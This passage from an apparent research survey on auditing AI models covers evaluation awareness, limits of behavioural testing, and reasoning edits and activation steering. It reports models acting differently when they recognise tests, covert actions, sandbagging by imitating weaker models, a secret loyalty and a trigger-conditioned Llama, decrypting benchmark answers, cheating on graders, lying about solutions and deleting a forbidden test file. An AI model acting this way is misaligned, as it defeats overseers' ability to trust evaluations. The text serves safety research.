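Arghal and colleagues used these maps to check whether each move made sense given what the model appeared to represent. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, so an inaccurate map could explain them without any second goal. This is the main benefit of adding probes, because auditors could not learn it from the moves alone.

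The 57.9% figure needs some caution because two of the four possible moves on an open grid usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a badly wrong map would make some mistakes look sensible. The share fell to 37.4% on the most maze-like grids, where there is usually only one right move. Overall, the real grid predicted about 87% of the agent's moves, slightly more than the decoded map did. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reducing a blurred map to a single goal position loses information, and allowing several likely positions did account for more of the moves.

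Other probes recovered part of the agent's plan. Using activations recorded after the model had reasoned about the grid, they predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

The probes only read activations, so they cannot show whether the decoded information affects the agent's choices. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Doing this in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, did not change the agent's moves. Replacing activations in all layers at once did change the moves, but only at the text of the grid or immediately before the move. The model's activations contain a rough map that fits much of its behaviour,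 but these experiments do not establish that the agent uses it to choose where to go.

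## Query-only testing of models that can recognise a test

An auditor can vary an agent's environment to learn its goal, but this method becomes unreliable if the agent can recognise a test. The text given to a language model often reveals why it was written. Exam-style questions suggest a test, as does a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. If the model's behaviour depends on such cues, the auditor's choice of test affects how the model acts as well as which situations it meets.

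Current models can pick up these cues. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own conversations into tests and ordinary use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests and 5.38% of real conversations. But sorting records on request is easier than noticing a test unprompted. In tests of alignment, the model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in only 1.2 to 26.8% of samples.

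### Many hypotheses fit the same test results

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as an identifiability problem. An evaluation E is a fixed procedure that can produce only a finite set of interaction histories, H_E. The model's policy π(a | h, z) gives the probability of each action a after a history h, given any other information z available to the model. A model is *evaluation-aware* if its policy depends on a signal Z that carries information about the evaluation, meaning that the mutual information I(Z; E) is above zero. This definition doesn't require any intention to deceive, so it covers a model that has come to rely on a feature that tests happen to share, as well as one that uses the feature to pursue different objectives inside and outside tests.

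A hypothesis θ, in this framework, is a complete account of how the model would act in every possible interaction. The *indistinguishability set* contains all hypotheses that give the same probabilities as the true one for everything the evaluation could record. Santos-Grueiro's theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on the finite set H_E.
2. The possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on the signal.
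3. At least two different hypotheses agree on H_E but disagree elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no behavioural test that uses E can tell those two hypotheses apart. At each step of a test, each action has the same probability under both policies, for every signal value that can occur in tests. Multiplying these probabilities gives each test history the same probability under both hypotheses, so any score calculated from the histories has the same distribution.

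The third assumption comes close to stating the conclusion, and any finite test leaves some inputs untried even if the model cannot recognise tests. Evaluation awareness explains why adding more tests of the same kind may not close this gap. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents crossing a grid that contains lava. Guardrails are always visible in tests but present only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, and the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

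Santos-Grueiro also showed that a real language model can behave this way. A version of Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with about 3 billion parameters, always gave one harmless response when its instructions explicitly indicated a test and a different harmless response when they indicated deployment. This does not show that ordinary training produces such models. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model gave the intended response in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and about two thirds of its replies matched neither expected response. An auditor who varied the wording would have noticed odd replies, but would not have seen the deployment response, because the model never gave it when the reworded instructions indicated a test.

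The paper also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change. If tests and deployment are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any particular action can differ between them by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in natural units, that the model's input gives about which setting it is in. If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. More realistic tests lower I and so tighten the limit. The limit is of little use for rare failures, however, because I would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹³ to guarantee that the probability of a failure differs by less than one in a million.

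### How many queries a rare behaviour requires

Some faults appear only on particular inputs, which Srivastava (2026) calls triggers in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. Let ε be the share of test inputs that are triggers and δ their share in deployment. The two can differ widely without any deception. For example, a self-driving car may encounter snow in very few tests and then go to an owner who drives in snow nearly every day.

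As in the calculation for model B, an auditor who draws m test inputs at random misses every trigger with probability (1 − ε)^m. The auditor needs about ln(1/η)/ε queries to draw at least one trigger with probability 1 − η. If one test input in ten thousand is a trigger, a 95% chance requires about 30,000 queries. The auditor must also recognise the unsafe output when it appears.

Srivastava then asks how accurately an auditor can estimate the risk in deployment. Let L be the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, with harm measured from 0 to 1. For a *passive* auditor, who only draws random test inputs, the expected error is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m for at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe, whatever estimation method the auditor uses. If mε is at most 1/6, this bound is at least (5/24)δL. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 queries, ε is 0.0001, half of all deployment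 inputs are triggers and L is 1. About 90% of such audits include no trigger, and in those audits both models produce the same record even though their risks differ by 0.5. The expected error for at least one of them is therefore at least 0.10.

An *adaptive* auditor chooses each query in light of the earlier replies. The minimum error for such an auditor is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is at least 7εL/32 if mε is at most 1/8. With the same ε and L, that comes to about 0.00002, nearly 5,000 times smaller than the passive figure. The bound is so small because it relies on models whose triggers are, on average, no more common in deployment than in tests, which leaves little risk to misjudge. It therefore does not show that an adaptive auditor could mistake a very dangerous model for a safe one. Srivastava also shows that such a mistake is possible if someone has deliberately hidden the triggers and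 if unproven cryptographic assumptions hold. Even a rare fault can matter at scale, since a failure rate of 0.0001 means about 100 failures in a million conversations.

The paper presents white-box access as a way around these limits. Its white-box auditor uses a probe to detect when the model is treating an input as a trigger. But the paper's definition also lets this auditor sample inputs from deployment, which the passive and adaptive auditors cannot do. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both on triggers and on other inputs, Srivastava's formula requires about 62,000 deployment inputs and as many test inputs to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. That may be too optimistic, because the formula's correction for the probe's mistakes is exact only in special cases.

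A query-only auditor with the same deployment inputs could run the model on them and average the harm. About 740 inputs would be enough for the same accuracy, by a standard inequality that Srivastava also uses. This assumes that the auditor can judge how harmful each output is, and that the model responds to a copied input as it would to the original. If both hold, access to deployment inputs may be more useful than access to internals.

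### One violation refutes a claim that no number of passes can prove

Query access can be enough to show that a model has an ability or a fault, but it cannot by itself show that the model lacks one. One observed violation refutes the claim that a model never does something, but no number of passed tests can prove that claim. Similarly, one success shows that a model can do a task, but repeated failure may only mean that the auditor prompted it poorly or that the model held back.

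In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves a version of this asymmetry for the ability to tell inputs apart, which other abilities depend on. If a model confuses two inputs that need different answers, it must give both the same answer and get at least one wrong. If it can distinguish every pair of inputs that the evaluator can, and each question has an acceptable answer, then some way of responding would pass every test the evaluator can mark. A model can therefore act as though it noticed less than it does, but not as though it noticed more, so passing a test sets only a minimum for this ability.

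No behavioural test, however difficult its questions, can therefore expose a model that imitates a weaker one exactly. If the imitation is imperfect, the evaluator may still be unable to perceive the difference, and perceiving it would not show that the model is hiding anything. Mahran concludes that anyone who infers from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model is cooperating. The theorem does not establish whether a given model could work out such an imitation or would attempt it.

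A query-only audit can fail even when the model's imitation is inexact. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested five fixed query-only techniques on a language model with a secret loyalty. The techniques never detected the loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom the model favoured, and even then none succeeded in more than 17% of attempts.

Passed tests can still support a claim about how common a behaviour is. If 30,000 inputs drawn at random from a population produce no violations, an auditor can be 95% confident that the violation rate in that population is below about 1 in 10,000. But if the model recognises all 30,000 as tests, the result applies only to inputs that it recognises as tests.

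Claims that a model has an ability also need careful wording. When Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the answers to BrowseComp, it showed that it could obtain them, but not that it could find them through the kind of research the test was meant to measure.

### Deciding which safety claims survive

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much a behaviour changes between tests and ordinary use. The differential is ED = P_T − P_D, where P_T is the average rate of the behaviour in test-like contexts and P_D is its rate on the same tasks in contexts that resemble deployment. Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model might be less honest outside tests but equally good at programming.

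The differential cannot be calculated from an average over both kinds of context. Suppose one model shows a behaviour in every test and never in deployment, while another shows it half the time in both. If an evaluation mixes the contexts equally, both models score 0.5, but their differentials are 1 and 0. The paper then sorts safety claims by how well they hold up once an auditor knows about a difference.

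| Label | Kind of claim | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | The model can do something, or the test rate is an upper or lower limit | The claim holds under the tested conditions. A limit also holds in deployment if the auditor has verified the direction of the difference |
| ED-degraded | A behaviour has a particular rate in deployment | The test narrows the plausible range but does not give a reliable estimate |
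| ED-inverted | The deployment rate is below (or above) a safety threshold | The claim holds only for test-like contexts, because deployment crosses the threshold |
| ED-undetermined | Any claim for which the auditor cannot estimate the difference | The auditor treats the claim as weakened and specifies what evidence would settle it |

In the paper's example of an inverted claim, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of cases in deployment. Other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, so ED is −0.20. The deployment rate is then 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, well above the 10% limit, although the test rate was below it.

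The paper describes an audit protocol for applying the scheme, called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation). The auditor first writes the safety claim in a measurable form, then builds test-like and deployment-like contexts and checks whether people and other models can tell them apart. Next, the auditor looks for evidence that the model recognises tests, runs the same tasks in both sets of contexts, and removes suspected cues one at a time to see which matter. Finally, the auditor reports the original claim alongside whatever weaker claim the evidence supports.

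Most of these checks need only query access. An auditor can compare the model's behaviour between contexts, remove cues from the prompts, and check the model's outputs, or its reasoning if the developer makes that visible, for remarks about being tested. Only the search for internal signs of recognition usually needs the developer's cooperation. Vishwarupe and colleagues prioritise behaviour partly so that outside auditors don't have to depend on that cooperation.

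However, query access does not tell an auditor what deployment looks like. A model like B complies only when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises the supposedly deployment-like prompts as tests too, it will comply in both sets, and the measured differential will be zero. Even if human reviewers cannot tell the two sets apart, the model may do so using a feature they missed. Some tasks also exist only as tests, so they have no natural deployment version to compare. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that if the developer alone decides what counts as deployment-like, the audit will reproduce the unequal access to information that it was meant to check.

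### How much recognition changes behaviour

The theorems describe what can happen, and Srivastava acknowledges that they do not imply typical trained models behave this way. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that in open language models, detecting a test is only weakly connected to behaving differently, though it studies the change in behaviour in depth in only one model.

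Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable production situations, which is less worrying than the reverse. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for substantially improved its performance if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened it if the purpose was wrong. An auditor who checks only whether a model has recognised a test may therefore miss how the model's belief about the test's purpose affects its behaviour.

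More recent models may respond differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task where models could cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment needed only query access. It tested just this one change to the prompt, chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

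Even a developer with internal access may not report how awareness of a test changed a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. But cheema objects that the company gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without this, readers cannot tell which way to adjust the test results.

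### Realistic inputs and deployment records

Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by making them more like ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), about work at Britain's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an artificial test environment. Suspicion that appears only in the test environment is a flaw in the test, but suspicion that the same task also causes in deployment need not make the test unrepresentative. The researchers took tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code, a programming agent, and ran them through the test setup.

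Making a test more realistic does not always reveal more misbehaviour. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes work on Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost zero.

Williams and colleagues went further by using real conversations with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They then counted how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and used the rates as forecasts. GPT-5.2 labelled these simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. All three of the study's measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in production.

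The team checked the forecasts against what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the kinds of disallowed content where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. For GPT-5.4, though, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Its worst error was in predicting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seemed to come from differences between the simulation's technical environment and the real one.

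An outside auditor can try a version of this without private records. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. When graders could not see the models' reasoning, which an outside auditor might also lack, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant. These results support combining query access with good samples of real use, at least for chat. The team did not test whether public data works as well for agents that use tools.

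A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, partly address this by getting more information from each query. They estimate the probability p that a query would produce a harmful reply, rather than recording whether one reply was harmful. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line predicts how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce a harmful reply. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

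Most of these experiments used the probabilities the model assigned to particular words, which many query-only auditors cannot see. These auditors can instead estimate p by repeating each query many times, but this is expensive. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, p is zero for every recognised query, so the auditor has no trend to extend.

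## Editing reasoning and activations to remove a model's belief that it is being tested

An auditor with deeper access can try to remove the model's belief that it is being tested, instead of making the test harder to recognise. The auditor can then check more directly the claim that the model would behave as well if it did not think it was being tested. In the notation for models A and B, where Z is the belief and Y = 1 means good behaviour, the claim is that P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 0)) is no lower than the rate of good behaviour when the model recognises the test.

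Without such a check, a developer may have to discard its test results. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that put Claude Haiku 4.5 in far-fetched scenarios to see whether it would commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. According to the model's documentation, quoted by Willison (2025), the model had often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic expected that the model had usually recognised the tests even when it didn't say so, and therefore did not trust the results to represent real situations.

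### Editing o3's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. They produce text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, including the reasoning so far. An auditor who can edit that reasoning can therefore change what the model does next. In outline, the method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a test and save its reasoning up to the point where it acts.
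2. Find any passages where the model speculates that it is being tested.
3. Delete or rewrite those passages and leave the rest alone. For the reverse experiment, insert such a passage where there was none.
4. Let the model continue from the edited text, and count how often it misbehaves.

During a joint project on preventing scheming, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, and counted its covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that removing test-aware reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

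The two starting rates presumably differ because the experimenters could remove reasoning about being tested only from runs that contained it and insert it only into runs that did not. If so, o3 acted covertly in 13.2% of the runs where it mentioned a test and 24.5% of the runs where it did not, a gap of 11.3 percentage points. Removing the reasoning raised the rate by 11.0 points, almost the whole gap, which is good evidence that the reasoning itself made a difference. The gap alone would not show this, because o3 could have tended to mention tests in scenarios where it would have behaved well anyway.

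Inserting remarks lowered the rate by only 5.9 points. Perhaps an inserted remark fits the surrounding reasoning less well than one the model produced itself. Some of the difference may also be due to chance. Apollo Research gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures.

Deleting a remark about being tested from a model's reasoning does not necessarily remove the belief behind it. The prompt still contains whatever clues made the model suspicious, and the model can draw the same conclusion again without writing it down. If the belief improves behaviour and survives the edit, an auditor who compares behaviour with and without the remark will underestimate the improvement. An edit can also remove more than the belief. If the model wrote, "This is probably a test of my honesty, so I should tell the user about the error," deleting the sentence removes a reminder to be honest along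 with the mention of a test. An auditor could check whether losing the reminder affected the model's behaviour by substituting a sentence that recommends honesty without mentioning tests.

Reasoning edits will reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

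### Steering Claude away from the idea of a test

Another method, called steering, changes the model's activations. The auditor first writes pairs of prompts that are alike except that one indicates a test. One pair Anthropic used described the assistant either as "an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" or as an AI having a conversation with a user. The auditor records the model's activations on both prompts and subtracts those for the non-test prompt from those for the test prompt. The difference, averaged if there are many pairs, is a list of numbers, v, that gives a direction from "not a test" towards "test".

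The auditor then runs the model on the real test and adds αv to its activations at each step. A positive α pushes the model towards treating the situation as a test, a negative α pushes it away, and the size of α sets the strength of the push. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steers six open-weight models this way, in either direction.

Anthropic applied negative steering to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and published the results in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety. The researchers tried four directions: two from prompts that indicated either an evaluation or ordinary use, one from the pair about a simulated conversation, and one from prompts that called a scenario fictional or real. For comparison, they also steered with directions from pairs unrelated to safety, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

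The push was about a tenth of the average size of the activations in the model's middle layer, which was roughly the strongest push that kept garbled or otherwise unusual outputs negligible. Its effects varied greatly between tests.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Result of suppressing test awareness |
|---|---|
| Automated audits, in which another AI model plays out many scenarios | Moderately more misbehaviour with the simulated-conversation direction, and much smaller effects with the other three |
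| Scenarios inviting sabotage of research, framing someone for a crime, or blackmail | Misbehaviour stayed near zero |
| Instructions to mislead a user subtly | Cooperation stayed near zero |
| Prompts that invite flattery or undue agreement | Scores stayed near zero, with no meaningful difference from the random directions |
| Questions on practical biology | No significant change in accuracy, so no sign that the model had been holding back |

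In the automated audits, steering mainly made the model more willing to help users with harmful requests and to follow harmful operator instructions. The steered model misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did without steering, but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic repeated the audits on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, using new activation directions for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Suppressing any of the three reduced how often the model mentioned being tested and moderately increased its misbehaviour. Cooperation with misuse again rose most. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. In the same test on Claude Opus 4.7, the effect on deception and important omissions was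 slightly larger than in earlier models, but still modest.

As with o3, the models behaved somewhat worse when edits weakened their belief that they were being tested. But the rates are not comparable, because the experimenters used different tests and edits.

### Misbehaviour caused by the edit itself

The main difficulty with steering as a test of goals is that the edit itself can cause misbehavior. Suppose a model behaves well whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but starts to misbehave when an auditor steers it to remove its belief that it is being tested. The auditor might conclude that the model had a hidden disposition to misbehave, when in fact the edit had damaged it.

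Steering can make a model less accurate. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) steered several small language models that had to decide whether to refuse a question or point out a conflict in their source documents. Edits to the last few layers sometimes greatly reduced accuracy, especially in one called Granite.

Random directions control for general damage of this kind. If any push of a given size makes a model careless, a direction based on trains arriving and leaving should too. In the audits of Opus 4.6, the random directions had much less effect than the simulated-conversation direction, so general disruption probably does not explain most of the increase.

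But the controls do not rule out more specific damage. Anthropic suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises attempts at misuse. In one audit scenario, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant on an illegal online market, and a simulated user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, citing the real dangers of nuclear proliferation, while its activations indicated that it took the conversation for a safety test. The same request gave it grounds to suspect both a test and a crime. If steering weakens suspicion in general, even a model with no hidden disposition will comply with more harmful requests.

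The results for Opus 4.6 fit this explanation rather well, because cooperation with misuse increased while sabotage and blackmail stayed near zero. They also fit the more worrying explanation that the model is less careful with real users than with testers. An auditor could try to distinguish the two by making the same edit in ordinary conversations, including some with real attempts at misuse. The model mostly doesn't believe it is being tested in these conversations, so an edit that removes only that belief should change very little. If the model starts to help with misuse here too, the edit has probably weakened its ability to recognise misuse.

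### Trying several strengths and several directions

Varying the steering strength, α, also helps. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) included runs with α = 0 and always had the model choose its most probable next word, so any difference between steered and unsteered outputs was due to steering alone. The runs with α = 0 also showed whether the experiment's software changed the model's answers by itself.

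Misbehaviour that increases steadily as α rises from small values is more convincing than a sudden jump at the strength where the model's writing starts to become incoherent. But a steady increase does not rule out weakened suspicion as the explanation, because suspicion might also weaken steadily.

Stronger steering may even reverse the effect. Anthropic steered Mythos Preview along a direction associated with unsafe and risky code, in a task where the model had searched for login credentials. Suppressing the direction made the model continue the task by ordinary means. Moderately amplifying it also reduced the search for credentials, but because the model refused more often. In some other tasks, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour, and refusals replaced it only when the amplification was stronger. Anthropic's explanation is that the direction represents both the idea of a forbidden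 action and disapproval of it. An auditor who tried only one strength could easily misinterpret the result.

If steering has no effect, the auditor may have chosen a poor direction. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method fixed and changed only the activations used to build the direction. This substantially changed how often steering succeeded, across three models and four kinds of task. With Opus 4.6, for example, an auditor who tried only the direction for fictional and real scenarios would have concluded that test awareness hardly mattered.

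Trying many directions creates the opposite risk, that one will appear to work by chance. If four useless directions each had an independent 5% chance of producing a seemingly significant effect, the chance that at least one did would be about 19%. The result for Opus 4.6 is more credible because the direction that increased misbehaviour also reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. Even so, auditors would do better to choose the direction using one set of scenarios and measure its effect on another.

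An auditor can also check the method on a model whose behaviour in deployment is already known, as Hua and colleagues (2025) did in *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed*. Anthropic took two of its four steering directions for Opus 4.6 from the same paper. The edit works on that model if steering during a test brings out the known deployment behaviour, but has caused damage if it brings out some other fault. An edit that works on one model may still fail on another, because a belief that training deliberately planted may be easier to find and suppress than one that developed by itself.

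### Beliefs that the model does not put into words

A model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them. Anthropic looked for this in Opus 4.6 during the blackmail scenario, one of its less realistic tests. The researchers used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, at 50 random points in each response. They counted a response as showing unspoken awareness if any of the 50 descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about being evaluated.

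Steering almost eliminated spoken awareness of being tested. It also substantially reduced unspoken awareness, from a very high rate to a fairly high one. The steered model may therefore still have recognised the scenario as a test when it refrained from blackmail, so the near-zero rate of blackmail is weak evidence of what the model would do if it believed the scenario was real.

Anthropic's counting rule could overstate how much awareness remained after steering. If the oracle wrongly mentioned an evaluation at 1% of points, and these errors were independent, about 39% of responses would have at least one false mention among their 50 descriptions. The drop after steering is easier to trust than the absolute rates, because Anthropic used the same rule with and without steering.

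Anthropic measured unspoken awareness more widely in Mythos Preview. It removed audit transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation or monitoring, then examined the activations at the marker that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming reply. The model showed awareness of a test in 7.6% of turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. An auditor who read only the transcripts would have missed most of the clear cases. Apollo Research splits the 7.6% into 6.5% unspoken and 0.8% spoken, which leaves about 0.3% that presumably showed both signs.

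As a control, Anthropic applied the same method to 465 records of its staff using Claude Code for real work. Seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed unspoken awareness of being tested, and none showed spoken awareness, so the tool rarely raises false alarms in everyday programming. Anthropic cautions that the rate might be higher in real situations with more at stake, which most resemble its audits.

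Unspoken awareness of being tested was especially common in some kinds of scenario, such as those that threatened to shut the model down or gave it great autonomy when a lot was at stake. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in these scenarios and in others. This is mildly reassuring, but it is only a correlation. The scenarios differ in many other ways, and some may be harder than others to handle well.

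### How far to trust a translation of activations

The Mythos Preview figures depend on a tool that translates activations into text, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The tool uses two copies of the language model. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for close reproductions, so the description has to carry useful information about the activation.

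This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. A description could help the reconstructor while including details that do not correspond to anything the model is representing. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models. They also checked their findings about Opus 4.6 with independent methods, including changing the prompt and analysing activations in other ways.

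Other methods do not always match the translations. Anthropic used pairs of prompts to build a separate probe for test awareness in Mythos Preview, but the probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the translations. In another case, during training, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The translations suggested that it was thinking about a grader at about 10% of points in the text. A method that breaks activations down into separate features found signs that the model knew it was breaking a rule, but no signs that it was thinking about a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the translations because they mentioned grading so often, and suspected that the other method had failed to detect these thoughts. The researchers did not test whether the apparent thoughts affected the model's behavior.

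Lindsey sees a growing need to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly. An auditor does best to treat a translation of activations as a lead. If it suggests that a model behaved well because it noticed a test, the auditor can suppress the idea of being tested and see whether the behaviour changes.

### When a model notices the steering

Steering may itself reveal to a model that it is being tested. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report when someone had added a direction to their activations and what concept it represented. The best detection rate for concepts left out of the training was 95.5%, with no false alarms on unsteered runs.

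Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. On a test of factual knowledge, the models were 4 to 25 percentage points more susceptible to steering after fine-tuning. They were also more likely to comply with harmful requests, even when they were not steered.

These models had received special training, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary models notice steering. But it does show that auditors cannot assume steering will go unnoticed. A model that noticed an edit might infer that researchers were examining it and become more cautious, even though the auditor wanted it to think it was unobserved.

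Auditors can also steer with random directions to check whether a model becomes more cautious simply because it notices an edit. If it does, random steering should improve its behaviour. If random steering changes little, as in the tests of Opus 4.6, this effect is probably not very important. A model might still notice some directions more easily than others, so an auditor should also ask the steered model whether anything seems unusual and check its activations for signs that it still suspects a test.

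### Evidence from newer models

Newer Claude models recognise tests more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic also found significant rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always express.

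Anthropic used a stricter measure to find that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the activations connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. As cheema notes, the share was lower for earlier models, at 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

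This measure is about causes, but the method only reads activations. A judge may see a thought about testing just before a decision and infer that it caused the decision, even when the model would have made the same decision without it. Steering the model away from test awareness in the same scenarios, with random directions for comparison, would estimate how often the choice changes and whether it changes for the worse. Anthropic's report lacks this estimate, according to cheema.

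Behavioural tests suggest that the effect of removing a model's belief that it is being tested may have changed since Opus 4.6. peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of a set of artificial environments designed to tempt it. But it did cheat on a task from a real programming benchmark with exploitable grading, and it sometimes lied about what its solutions did. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, despite its much better record in the artificial environments. If that is right, the modest effects of steering in earlier models are a poor guide to its effects in Fable 5.2, and auditors need to repeat the edits on each new model.

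## What editing the refusal direction shows about a mechanism

Editing a model's activations often gives less support for a claim about mechanism than it seems to. For example, if steering a model away from the idea of a test makes it behave worse, an auditor may want to conclude that a belief about testing was making it behave better. Refusal is a good example to study because anyone can tell from the output whether a model has refused. Joshi and colleagues use it as their running example, citing Arditi and colleagues (2024), who made language models refuse by adding a direction to the models' activations.

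### Refusal on the three rungs

Let R be 1 if the model refuses a request and 0 if it complies, and let h be the activations in one layer.

On the association rung, an auditor records a layer's activations h for many prompts and trains a probe to predict R, whether the model refuses. If P(R = 1 | h) differs from P(R = 1), the auditor can decode refusal from that layer. This does not show that the model represents refusal there, or that the layer computes it, because the probe may be detecting the request's topic, which correlates with refusal.

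A probe can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis they used did not correct for the number of comparisons, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. A probe could still predict to some extent whether a film review was positive or negative. An auditor can guard against this by running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and comparing the results. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just below the usual 5% threshold.

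On the intervention rung, the auditor sets h to h* and compares P(R = 1 | do(h = h*)) with the usual refusal rate. A difference shows that editing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the auditor has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit will work against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards).

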